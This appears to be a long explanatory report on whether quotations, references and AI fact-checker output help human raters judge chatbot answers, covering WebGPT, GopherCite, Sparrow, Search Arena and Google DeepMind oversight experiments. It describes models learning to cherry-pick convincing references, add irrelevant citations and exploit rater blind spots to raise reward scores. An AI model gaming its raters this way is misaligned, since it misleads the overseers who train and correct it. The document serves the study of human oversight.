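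Without usable evidence, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start labetalol at 500 mg twice daily, five times the dose in the correct answer. None of the versions included the excerpts that the interviewees had asked for, so the experiment didn't test whether a line from a dosage guide beside the claim would have helped people notice the error.

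## Quotations and web pages given to people who rate models

A user who misses an error in a chatbot's advice about labetalol may make one bad decision, but if a paid rater misses it, the developer may train the model to repeat the error.

In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

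chance that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, or has it write many answers and keeps the one with the top score. Nobody checks at this stage whether the answers are true, so the kinds of errors that raters tended to approve get high scores.

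Training can multiply such errors. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one answer in 20 contains a false statement that raters find especially convincing, and that the reward model has learned to rank such answers above all others. A user who gets a single answer has a 5% chance of seeing a false statement of this kind. If the chatbot writes 64 answers and the developer shows the user only the top-scoring one, the chance is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. A real reward model would be less consistent, but OpenAI and DeepMind both used 64 answers in the projects described below.

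Evidence might help raters notice more errors before training begins. OpenAI and DeepMind (now part of Google DeepMind) built three systems on this idea between December 2021 and September 2022.

### WebGPT and the references it collected

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. The model typed commands to search Bing, open a link, scroll or save an extract from a page. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the saved extracts. Raters saw the answer with those extracts listed as references, so they judged the model by evidence it had picked.

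Nearly all the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most with university degrees. They answered about 6,200 questions themselves to show the model how to browse, and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, spending an average of ten minutes on each pair. Five of the contractors produced about half of the data.

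Raters judged whether each claim in an answer was "supported, i.e., either backed up by a reliable reference, or common knowledge". They also rated how trustworthy the references were. They then chose the more useful answer overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The guidelines listed unsupported information first among the things to consider. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do their own research, because that would have been difficult and subjective.

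The reward model learned only from raters' overall choices, even when a rater preferred an answer containing a claim they had marked as unsupported. Nakano and colleagues also tried training it to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

Raters preferred the best version of WebGPT to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. To compare WebGPT with the most popular answers on Reddit, Nakano and colleagues removed the references, hired new raters and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. These raters preferred WebGPT 69% of the time.

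Both figures measure preference, and a preferred answer can be wrong. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test how often WebGPT made things up, because they had found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications. They tested it instead on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 75% of its answers were true. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, an answer it had taken from an unreliable website.

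Nakano and colleagues warn that their method encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They suggested training models to look for evidence on both sides of a claim.

### GopherCite and its two questions

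Three months later, DeepMind published GopherCite, a model that gave raters less to read. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained it to answer a question and support the answer with one quotation from a page found through Google. Software forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so the model could not invent it.

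Raters saw the question, the answer, the title of the page and the quotation, but no web address. The instructions told them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might be deliberate lies. They were to rely only on what was on the screen, without searching, and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. For each answer they considered two questions:

- "Is the answer a plausible reply to the question?"
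- "Is the answer supported by the accompanying evidence?"

A reply was plausible if it would be reasonable in a conversation. An answer counted as supported only if the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true".

Plausibility and support are separate tests, and an answer can pass only one of them. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave an exact date in 1977, but the lines it quoted contain no date. Raters found this answer plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters found this supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

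On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters judged 80% of the best GopherCite version's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% for answers and passages chosen by human annotators. GopherCite's first attempts scored 50%, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 attempts raised this to 80%. On 121 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, the best result was 67%. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its own scores were lowest, the results rose to about 90% on the Google questions and 80% on the Explain Like I'm Five questions.

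Menick and colleagues warn that quoting "does not rule out claims supported by cherry-picked evidence". Their example is an answer that cites one study and can sound convincing to someone who doesn't know that several other teams failed to repeat the result.

One rating instruction may have made this problem worse. If two answers were otherwise equally good, raters could favour the one with less to read, for instance because its evidence was shorter. A shorter quotation saves the reader time but leaves out more of the page, and training on such choices can reward a model for cutting the sentence that would have changed the rater's mind.

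### A genuine quotation for a false answer

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA. One question was what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books. GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a passage that describes Guy Montag as "a fireman employed to burn outlawed books" and the houses where people hide them.

Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, although it is false. The quotation is genuine and matches the answer, but it comes from a page about *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a future society that bans books. The quoted sentence doesn't mention that Montag is a fictional character, so it reads like a description of a real job. Raters could see the page's title, but this helps only those who recognise the novel. One more sentence, stating that *Fahrenheit 451* is fiction, would have shown that the quotation doesn't describe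 real firemen.

In another case, GopherCite said that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted a passage that identifies this as the company's advertising slogan. Despite this context, raters marked the answer as supported too, although their comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. The instructions told them to reject any answer they knew to be false, but the training examples had not covered fiction, satire or slogans. Some raters apparently took "supported" to mean only that the quotation backed up the answer.

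On the TruthfulQA questions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. Another group of raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to a list of trusted correct answers, and judged 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also supported, 36.9% of all the answers were supported but not truthful, which is more than three in five of the supported answers. The questions were chosen to provoke falsehoods, so the rate would be much lower for ordinary questions.

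Learning to quote did not make the model more truthful on this test. The original Gopher model, which gave no evidence, was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because it more often avoided giving informative answers.

Menick and colleagues found that the task itself was one reason for this. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has little or nothing to quote in support of the true answer. Raters who reward only supported answers will then prefer a false answer with a quotation to a true answer without one. The problem disappears when someone has refuted the myth in writing. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the idea that we use only 10%.

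### Why raters can agree about support more easily than about truth

GopherCite also generated the claim that the ancestors of the domestic goat came from western Asia. Its quotation describes goats as "adapted from the wild bezoar ibex" in western Asia. Every rater compares the same two short texts to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, but would have to look into the history of goats to judge whether the claim is true. One might stop at an encyclopedia, while another might read about genetic studies that complicate the story, so even careful raters could disagree.

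Nakano and colleagues also argue that it is much easier to write a clear procedure for checking a claim against given sources than for checking whether the claim is true. Raters who follow the same procedure should agree more often, so a developer needs fewer ratings to train a model.

The argument is sensible, but neither team tested it by having raters judge the same answers with and without references and comparing how often they agreed. In the WebGPT project, two raters agreed on the overall choice 73% of the time, and raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. These figures cover usefulness as well as support, and there is no matching figure for raters without references. In the GopherCite project, agreement was partly due to selection, because DeepMind recruited its main pool of 113 raters by testing people on examples the researchers had already rated. People had to match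 the researchers' ratings at least 85% of the time to join, and only 24 of 100 qualified in the first round.

Agreement among raters also doesn't guarantee accuracy. DeepMind had at least three people rate each GopherCite answer and took the majority view, which works well against careless mistakes. If each of three raters has an independent 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. But if misleading quotations fool all three raters on the same 20% of answers, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single rater. The data would look clean because the raters agreed perfectly, and the reward model would learn their errors.

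Raters who judge truth directly by doing their own searches can find pages that the model left out, but they take longer, and the developer has to decide what to do when they disagree.

### Sparrow's evidence in conversation

DeepMind extended the method from single questions to conversations in September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that determined whether a reply needed a web search. If it searched, it wrote its reply from one fragment of a page, up to 500 characters long, which raters saw beside the reply.

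Before seeing any replies, raters answered "Should the AI search the internet to support its response?" They then judged whether each reply was plausible. For replies with evidence, they also answered "Is the response supported by the provided evidence from the internet?" According to a note, the evidence should convince them that the answer was correct. Finally, they picked the best of several replies.

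Raters judged 78% of the best Sparrow version's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported, compared with 61% for an untrained version that always searched. Sparrow showed or withheld evidence in line with raters' judgements more than 90% of the time. In 7% of cases, raters had said that a reply needed evidence but Sparrow gave none. They changed their minds in about half of these cases after reading the reply. Some of these replies were refusals, for instance to give medical advice, and contained nothing to check.

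Glaese and colleagues state that supported answers are not necessarily correct, and they made a small attempt to measure the difference. They collected 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a version without Sparrow's training or search results. Some of the researchers then checked the claims against outside sources. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies as fully true, compared with 44% of the other version's. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's replies as true or mostly true.

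That 80% is close to the 78% for supported replies only by coincidence, because the two figures come from different conversations and different judges. The fact-checkers had also helped build Sparrow, and the people who held the conversations weren't trying to get it to make mistakes. Glaese and colleagues say it isn't hard to find cases where Sparrow is wrong.

Glaese and colleagues warn that if a quotation has been taken out of context, raters may need further sources or arguments to judge the reply. They did not study whether the sources were trustworthy, and this caused trouble in another part of the project. DeepMind had given Sparrow a set of rules, and training reduced violations of most of them, but not of the bans on medical advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suspect that one reason was that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical claims and even stereotypes.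 A rater who checked only whether the page supported the reply would have approved some of these replies.

None of the three projects compared raters who had evidence with raters who judged the same answers without it. Their results show that developers can train models to give answers that raters consider well supported, but they don't show that the evidence made the raters more accurate. Google DeepMind later ran a controlled test of whether it does.

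### Crowd annotators compared with a search-using model

If rating support only requires comparing a claim with search results, a language model might be able to do it too. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their system splits a long answer into individual facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then searches Google several times for each fact and checks whether the results support it.

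Wei and colleagues took their human labels from an earlier project in which paid annotators had checked AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. The system and the annotators gave the same label to 72% of about 16,000 facts.

The researchers took a random sample of 100 facts on which the system and the annotators disagreed, and labelled these themselves with access to Google. By the researchers' labels, the system was right in 76 cases and the annotators in 19. The system also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

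The annotators and the system disagreed on 28% of the facts. If the sample is typical, the system alone was right on about 21% of all facts and the annotators alone on about 5%. Even if both were right whenever they agreed, the annotators' accuracy would be at most about 77% and the system's at most about 93%. The true figures could be lower, because the researchers checked only disagreements, and a person and a model can make the same mistake.

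The comparison also favoured the system because the annotators had checked each fact only against Wikipedia, while the system and the researchers who settled the disagreements used the whole web. Suppose a biography correctly named a musician's first school, which a local newspaper had reported but Wikipedia had not. An annotator who marked this as unsupported would have followed the instructions, yet the researchers would have counted it as an error. In some of the 76 cases, the annotators may have judged the evidence correctly but had less of it than the researchers did.

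The researchers who decided these cases had also built the system. The result would have been more convincing if independent judges had decided them without knowing which label came from the system. Still, a margin of four to one is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that crowd annotators' labels are a poor standard for measuring an automated fact-checker. For a developer, the choice of evidence may matter as much as the choice between people and models.

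### Votes between chatbots that search the web

By 2025, commercial chatbots routinely searched the web and cited what they found. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a public website where people could ask any question, get replies from two unnamed models with web search, drawn from a set of 13, and vote for the reply they preferred. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

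These voters had a freer task than the raters at OpenAI and DeepMind. Nobody asked them whether a source supported a claim, and only 19.3% of the questions were simple requests for a fact. The rest included requests for recommendations, explanations and analysis, which may have no single correct answer. Miroyan and colleagues therefore treat a vote as a personal preference. Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

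The researchers then estimated which features of a reply were associated with winning votes. They used the same kind of formula as a reward model, with an added term for each feature. The last column below shows the formula's result for two otherwise equal replies, one of which is one unit ahead on the feature. The units are standardised, so one unit does not mean one citation.

| Feature of the reply | Coefficient | Chance of winning the vote |
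|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 | 57% |
| More claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 | 57% |

The last two rows come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations. A language model split the replies into claims and judged whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Irrelevant citations helped a reply almost as much as supporting ones. They included citations to pages only loosely related to the claim and citations for claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

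Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users, which fits the small rise in trust that other researchers found when they added links to chatbot answers. But they stress that their analysis shows only correlations. Long, thorough replies make more claims and so contain more citations of every sort, and users may have voted for the thoroughness. The automated labels could also make the two kinds of citation look more alike than they are. If the language model mislabelled some good citations as irrelevant, for example because the software didn't retrieve the right part of the page, the "irrelevant" group would share some of the appeal of the "supporting" one.

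Other results suggest that voters considered more than the number of links. Models that reason at length before answering cited fewer sources than similar models that don't, yet the top three models on the site were all reasoning models. Users also cared somewhat about where a link led. Replies that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community blogs or social media did slightly better than others with the same number of citations, and replies that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. When Miroyan and colleagues read some losing replies, they found Wikipedia pages that were too broad for the question or out of date. In one case, a user asked about sports news, and the winning reply cited a news outlet's sports pages. DeepMind had told its raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, but a correct article can still be the wrong source for a question about recent news.

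Another experiment helps separate the effects of web search from those of visible citations. Miroyan and colleagues put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search, on a general chatbot site and hid the citations. Users had no clear preference over 544 comparisons, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without, and the rest ties. But they significantly preferred the version with search when the request was for a fact. With the citations hidden, they must have been responding to the text, which tended to contain more exact dates, names and figures. That is a good sign if the details were right, which the experiment did not check.

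Miroyan and colleagues released the votes and suggest that others could use them to train reward models, perhaps combined with separate measures of factual accuracy. Those measures would matter because a reward model trained on the votes alone would probably score an irrelevant citation nearly as highly as a supporting one. A chatbot trained with that model could then raise its scores by adding links without finding better evidence.

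## Google DeepMind's raters with search results, evidence and verdicts

In October 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a paper, since revised, on a controlled test of whether evidence makes raters more accurate. Nine groups of paid raters checked statements using different versions of an AI fact-checker's output, one version per group, and a tenth group worked without it. The AI was usually more accurate than the raters, so the researchers also tested when a statement should go to a person.

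The statements were 1,918 single sentences that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an example that the researchers generated to resemble the data, someone asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to judge is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters saw the whole reply, so they could tell that the elements were phosphorus and nitrogen. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the ground truth.

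The researchers recruited raters from Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. All the raters could search the web, including the group without AI help. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, Si and colleagues discouraged people from looking anything up. The DeepMind experiment therefore compared evidence chosen by an AI with whatever people could find for themselves, which is a harder test of the AI's evidence.

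Sophie Bridgers, a member of the team, explained why it chose fact-checking in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk she gave in July 2024, before the team had results to share. People already find fact-checking hard, and the accuracy of a claim is less subjective than the quality of a reply. The raters were worse at fact-checking than the AI, which was worse than expert fact-checkers. The team wanted to know whether raters and AI together could get closer to the experts.

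### How the AI fact-checker reached a verdict

The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on demonstrations by skilled human raters, who had followed the same steps and used the same search tool. Their example of its output concerns the statement that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

The AI first splits the statement into two claims: strawberries contain vitamin C, and the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day. It then searches the web for text that supports or contradicts each claim. Every query returns about five pages with a short extract from each, and the AI keeps searching until it has enough to judge both claims. It selects the most relevant quotations from the extracts, and software checks them word for word. The AI then explains its reasoning, in this case that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100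 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. It gives a verdict on each claim and calls the statement accurate only if both are.

One of the quotations in this example puts the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at between 5 and 50 mg per 100 grams, below the 58.8 mg in the explanation. The verdict may still be right, but a rater who read only the explanation wouldn't learn that the sources disagree, or that 100 grams of some strawberries provide only an eighth of the daily requirement.

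To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers had it repeat all the steps 50 times for each sentence. On average, about 33 of these attempts passed the automatic format checks. The verdict most of them reached became the AI's verdict, and the share that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 attempts called a sentence accurate and 13 called it inaccurate, the AI's verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence. The score can't fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts. Verdicts with higher confidence scores matched the ground truth more often.

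All but one of the groups with help saw material from only one attempt. The researchers chose the attempt that a reward model scored highest among those that agreed with the majority. In the invented case above, raters would see the highest-scoring of 20 reports and not learn that 13 others had reached the opposite verdict. When the majority was wrong, this selection could have made the error more convincing.

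### Which sentences the AI should leave to people

The researchers first had about five people rate each of the 1,918 sentences without AI help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so they must often have misjudged the same sentences.

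People can still improve the result if they judge only the sentences on which they are better than the AI. The researchers used the confidence score to look for these, and gave people the 280 sentences that scored 62% or less.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of the rater majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |

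The second row follows from the totals. People also found the first group of sentences harder, but their accuracy fell by only 11 points while the AI's fell by 32. The benefit of dividing the work is

gain = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them).

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, a statistically significant gain that raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Even perfect raters could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%, because most of the AI's errors were among the sentences it kept.

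The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they should have set it on one batch and tested it on another, and a new batch would probably show a smaller gain. The exact cut-off doesn't seem critical, though, since a range of values below 74% also beat the AI alone.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, calls this division of work the dominant way to combine people and language models, and cites earlier work in which it cut costs by 50% to 96%. But people may judge differently once they know that a machine has passed them its difficult cases. An earlier DeepMind project, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), tested this with wildlife conservation data and found that people's accuracy changed significantly depending on what they learned about the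 AI's prediction and its decision to defer to them. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will do as well on the cases an AI defers as they did on a mixed batch.

### When confidence does not reveal the errors

Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind experiment, also led a follow-up with a newer model and a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 Prolific participants on questions that tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long texts and detecting deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Dividing the questions between the model and the participants by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%.

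That gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions. The experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't establish whether the gain was real. The gain was small partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even someone who always knew which to believe would have scored only about 78%. The model's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

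Xu and colleagues also tested showing participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance, but it isn't by the DeepMind team's measure, because participants did no worse with help than without it even where the model was wrong. Their reading of individual cases is better evidence of over-reliance, because it found participants fixing on the model's first suggestion and discounting the second even when it was correct.

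### Nine kinds of help

For the main test of AI help, the DeepMind researchers used only sentences for which the AI's confidence was low. Each of the ten groups had 256 paid hours. One group saw the AI's search queries and the results. Another also saw the quotations the AI had selected, with links to the source pages. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score, sometimes with the quotations. The last group saw two full reports side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

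The table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
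| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The group without help was accurate on 67.3% of these sentences, a figure that appears more than once in the paper's text. A chart caption gives 69.3%, which would make the gain from quotations four points instead of six, but only 67.3% fits the other results. The group scored 71.3% on the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right and 61.5% on the rest, for a weighted average of about 67.4%.

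Quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who had quotations did eight points better than raters without help, although they never saw the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, they did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI took its quotations from the extracts in the search results, so the group that saw only the results had much the same text, but without the AI's selection. A rater who opened a list of queries, each with five results, still had to work out which extracts mattered, and may have found it just as easy to start a new search. This explanation is tentative because the groups with and without quotations did not differ significantly.

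### What happened when raters saw the verdict

Raters who saw the quotations with the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences that the AI had misjudged, about 16 points below raters without help. On 280 sentences, the reasoning and verdict would prevent about 25 mistakes by a typical rater where the AI was right and cause about 18 where it was wrong.

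The researchers had tried to prevent this. They told raters that the fact-checker was still learning and that they should be critical of it, and labelled each verdict as one that "could be incorrect". Adding the confidence score didn't solve the problem either. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the score did significantly worse than the group without help, whether they saw it with the full report or with only the verdict. This is surprising, because the scores on these sentences were all low, and raters had learned that a score of 65% meant roughly a 65% chance that the verdict was correct.

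On the sentences that the AI got wrong, raters who saw only a verdict and raters who saw reasoning without a verdict were both less accurate than raters without help. Neither difference was statistically significant, though one came close. The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to think that showing a verdict alone is safe. A verdict alone may persuade fewer people than one with supporting material.

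Compared with quotations, the full report raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points where the AI's verdict was right and lowered it by about 19 points where the verdict was wrong. The full report is therefore better overall only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, which is close to the rough break-even estimates from the Wikipedia and CSIRO experiments.

The AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences in this comparison, because the researchers had picked the ones it was unsure about. On sentences where it was more confident, some other kinds of help worked better than quotations, as expected from the break-even point. But the AI alone was more accurate on those sentences than every group of raters, so a developer would have had no reason to ask them.

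The two opposing reports led to no measurable over-reliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored them because they contained twice as much text as any other kind of help. The fact-checker had also never been trained to argue for a chosen side. Unlike these raters, the judges who gained from AI debate in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues could question the debaters over three rounds.

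### Whether six points could be luck

The result for quotations had a p-value of .023, meaning that a difference at least as large would appear about 2.3% of the time if quotations had no effect. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and each comparison was another chance to find a difference by luck. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be 1 − 0.977^9, or about 19%.

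The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Their test statistic, 2.269, corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of .023. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives about .21, well above the usual limit of .05. This correction is strict, especially when the comparisons share a control group, as these did. A less strict method might give a lower p-value, but the result on its own is weak evidence that quotations raise overall accuracy.

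Other parts of the experiment partly support it. Where the AI's verdict was right, every kind of help except the raw search results and the opposing reports raised accuracy significantly, so the eight-point gain from quotations is not an isolated result. The evidence that showing the full report did harm when the verdict was wrong is also much stronger, with a p-value below .001 that would survive the strict correction.

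It is less clear that raters should get quotations instead of the full report. Overall accuracy was 73.3% with quotations and 69.8% with quotations, reasoning and verdict, which was not a significant difference. Quotations did significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds of help: the opposing reports and the verdict with a confidence score. The reason to leave out the verdict is that it led raters to accept errors, which matters most when people are supposed to correct the AI.

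The researchers also repeated three of the conditions, but doubled the pay of raters who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. Without AI help, accuracy was 68.9%, hardly higher than before, though it rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had misjudged. With quotations, overall accuracy was 72.4%, a gain of 3.5 points that was not significant (p = .35). Both experiments are consistent with a true effect of that size, or with a larger one that chance reduced in the second experiment.

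Despite the bonus, raters who saw the full report without a confidence score did far worse on sentences with wrong verdicts than raters who had the same bonus and no help. Money had helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, but participants there also got feedback after each answer. The DeepMind raters got no bonus until they had finished, and raters who don't know which verdicts were wrong have little chance to become more careful.

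### The combined result of 91.3%

The researchers then combined the two methods. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and raters with search results and quotations decided the other 280 by majority vote. To get enough ratings per sentence, the researchers reran the quotation condition and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. In this rerun, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and the majority was right 84.5% of the time. With the AI's verdicts on the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

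The two-point increase was statistically significant, but the experiment can't show that the quotations caused it. The 89.3% came from the first round of ratings, when the task was new to everyone, while many of the raters behind the 91.3% may have done it before. The 91.3% was also based on more ratings per sentence, an average of 6.4 instead of 5.3, which tends to make a majority more reliable. A fair test would give practised raters the same sentences with and without quotations at the same time.

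### What practice changed

In a later wave of the study that did this, raters were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences without any AI help, nearly seven points more than the unaided group in the main comparison. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference. The full report with the verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%, significantly worse than no help. The same report without the confidence score had no significant effect.

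| How the sentences were judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI and new raters without help | 89.3% |
| AI and practised raters without help | 90.4% |
| AI and practised raters with quotations | 90.7% |

The last two rows come from the later wave and use a cut-off of 70%, which worked best there. Practised raters without help gained 2.7 points over the AI alone, and quotations added another 0.3 points, or about six sentences. The practised raters reached their result with only 3.6 ratings per sentence. Much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% could therefore have come from practice.

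The original gain from quotations may still have been real. Quotations might help beginners, who don't yet know what to search for, and become redundant once people have learned to find the same pages. The gain in the main comparison could also have been due to chance, or the benefit could be real but too small to detect in the later wave. For a company whose raters work on the same task for months, the result with practised raters is probably more relevant.

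The later raters may have done better for reasons other than practice. People who found the work easy may have been more likely to return. Returning raters could also have seen some of the sentences before, and a claim is easier to judge if you have already researched it. To isolate the effect of practice, an experiment would have to randomly assign some people to train first, then test everyone on new sentences.

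In other tasks, the benefit of practice seems to depend on whether people practise without AI help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who never asked for AI help with logic puzzles improved substantially from the first phase to the last. In the last phase, when nobody had help, they solved 3.86 items a minute, compared with 3.42 for people who had asked for help earlier. But people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to.

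*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a similar problem with a task closer to fact-checking. Over four weeks, people who discussed news items with an AI judged them better while they had its help, but became worse at spotting fake items on their own. They also came to ask the AI fewer questions and simply agree with it more often. If the same happens to raters, those who see verdicts every day could gradually lose the independent judgement that made them useful on cases that are difficult for the AI. The DeepMind researchers suggest building assistants that teach raters to check facts, but they have not tested one.

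### Sound evidence behind a wrong verdict

In the main comparison, quotations helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The researchers note that the second result is limited because they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was correct, not by whether the quotations were accurate and sufficient. An AI can reach a wrong verdict from good quotations by misreading the right passage or drawing the wrong conclusion from several.

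Suppose a chatbot wrote that 100 grams of strawberries always cover an adult's daily need for vitamin C. The fact-checker might quote both the 40 mg requirement and the range of 5 to 50 mg for the strawberries, overlook the lower end of the range and call the sentence accurate. A rater who saw only the quotations could compare 5 with 40 and reject the chatbot's claim. The researchers' table would count this as a success on a sentence where the AI's verdict was wrong, even though the rater had good evidence.

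If many of the wrong verdicts were of this kind, the 64.0% shows that people can use sound evidence to reach a better conclusion than the AI did, but it shows little about how they respond to quotations that are false or leave out the important part. The average could also combine a gain from good quotations with a loss from bad ones. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to label the quotations for each of the roughly 110 sentences that the AI misjudged, then compare raters' accuracy on sentences with and without sound evidence.

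## Evidence that is incomplete, one-sided or in conflict

The DeepMind experiment couldn't measure how people respond to bad evidence. To measure that, researchers have to control what is wrong with the evidence, as two teams have done. One withheld a necessary fact, and the other filled a page of search results with wrong answers. There is much less evidence on what people do when sources contradict each other.

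### Withholding a fact the reader needs

In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who asks which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. A question-answering system replies "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film. The paragraph confirms that she was in it but doesn't mention her nationality. Vikander is Swedish, so the answer is wrong, but only a reader who already knows her nationality can tell.

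The experiment used questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from at least two Wikipedia paragraphs. Everyone saw the paragraph that contained the correct answer, and some people also saw the other paragraph they needed, which the researchers call the background. BERT, a small and now old language model, answered each question by picking a phrase from the paragraph everyone saw. Goyal and colleagues used only questions on which BERT gave the same answer with and without the background, so all the groups judged the same answers.

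The researchers analysed responses from 95 Prolific participants, split into four groups. Each person judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Without background | With background |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 61% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence in correct judgements | 4.05 | 4.49 |
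| Confidence in wrong judgements | 3.55 | 3.89 |

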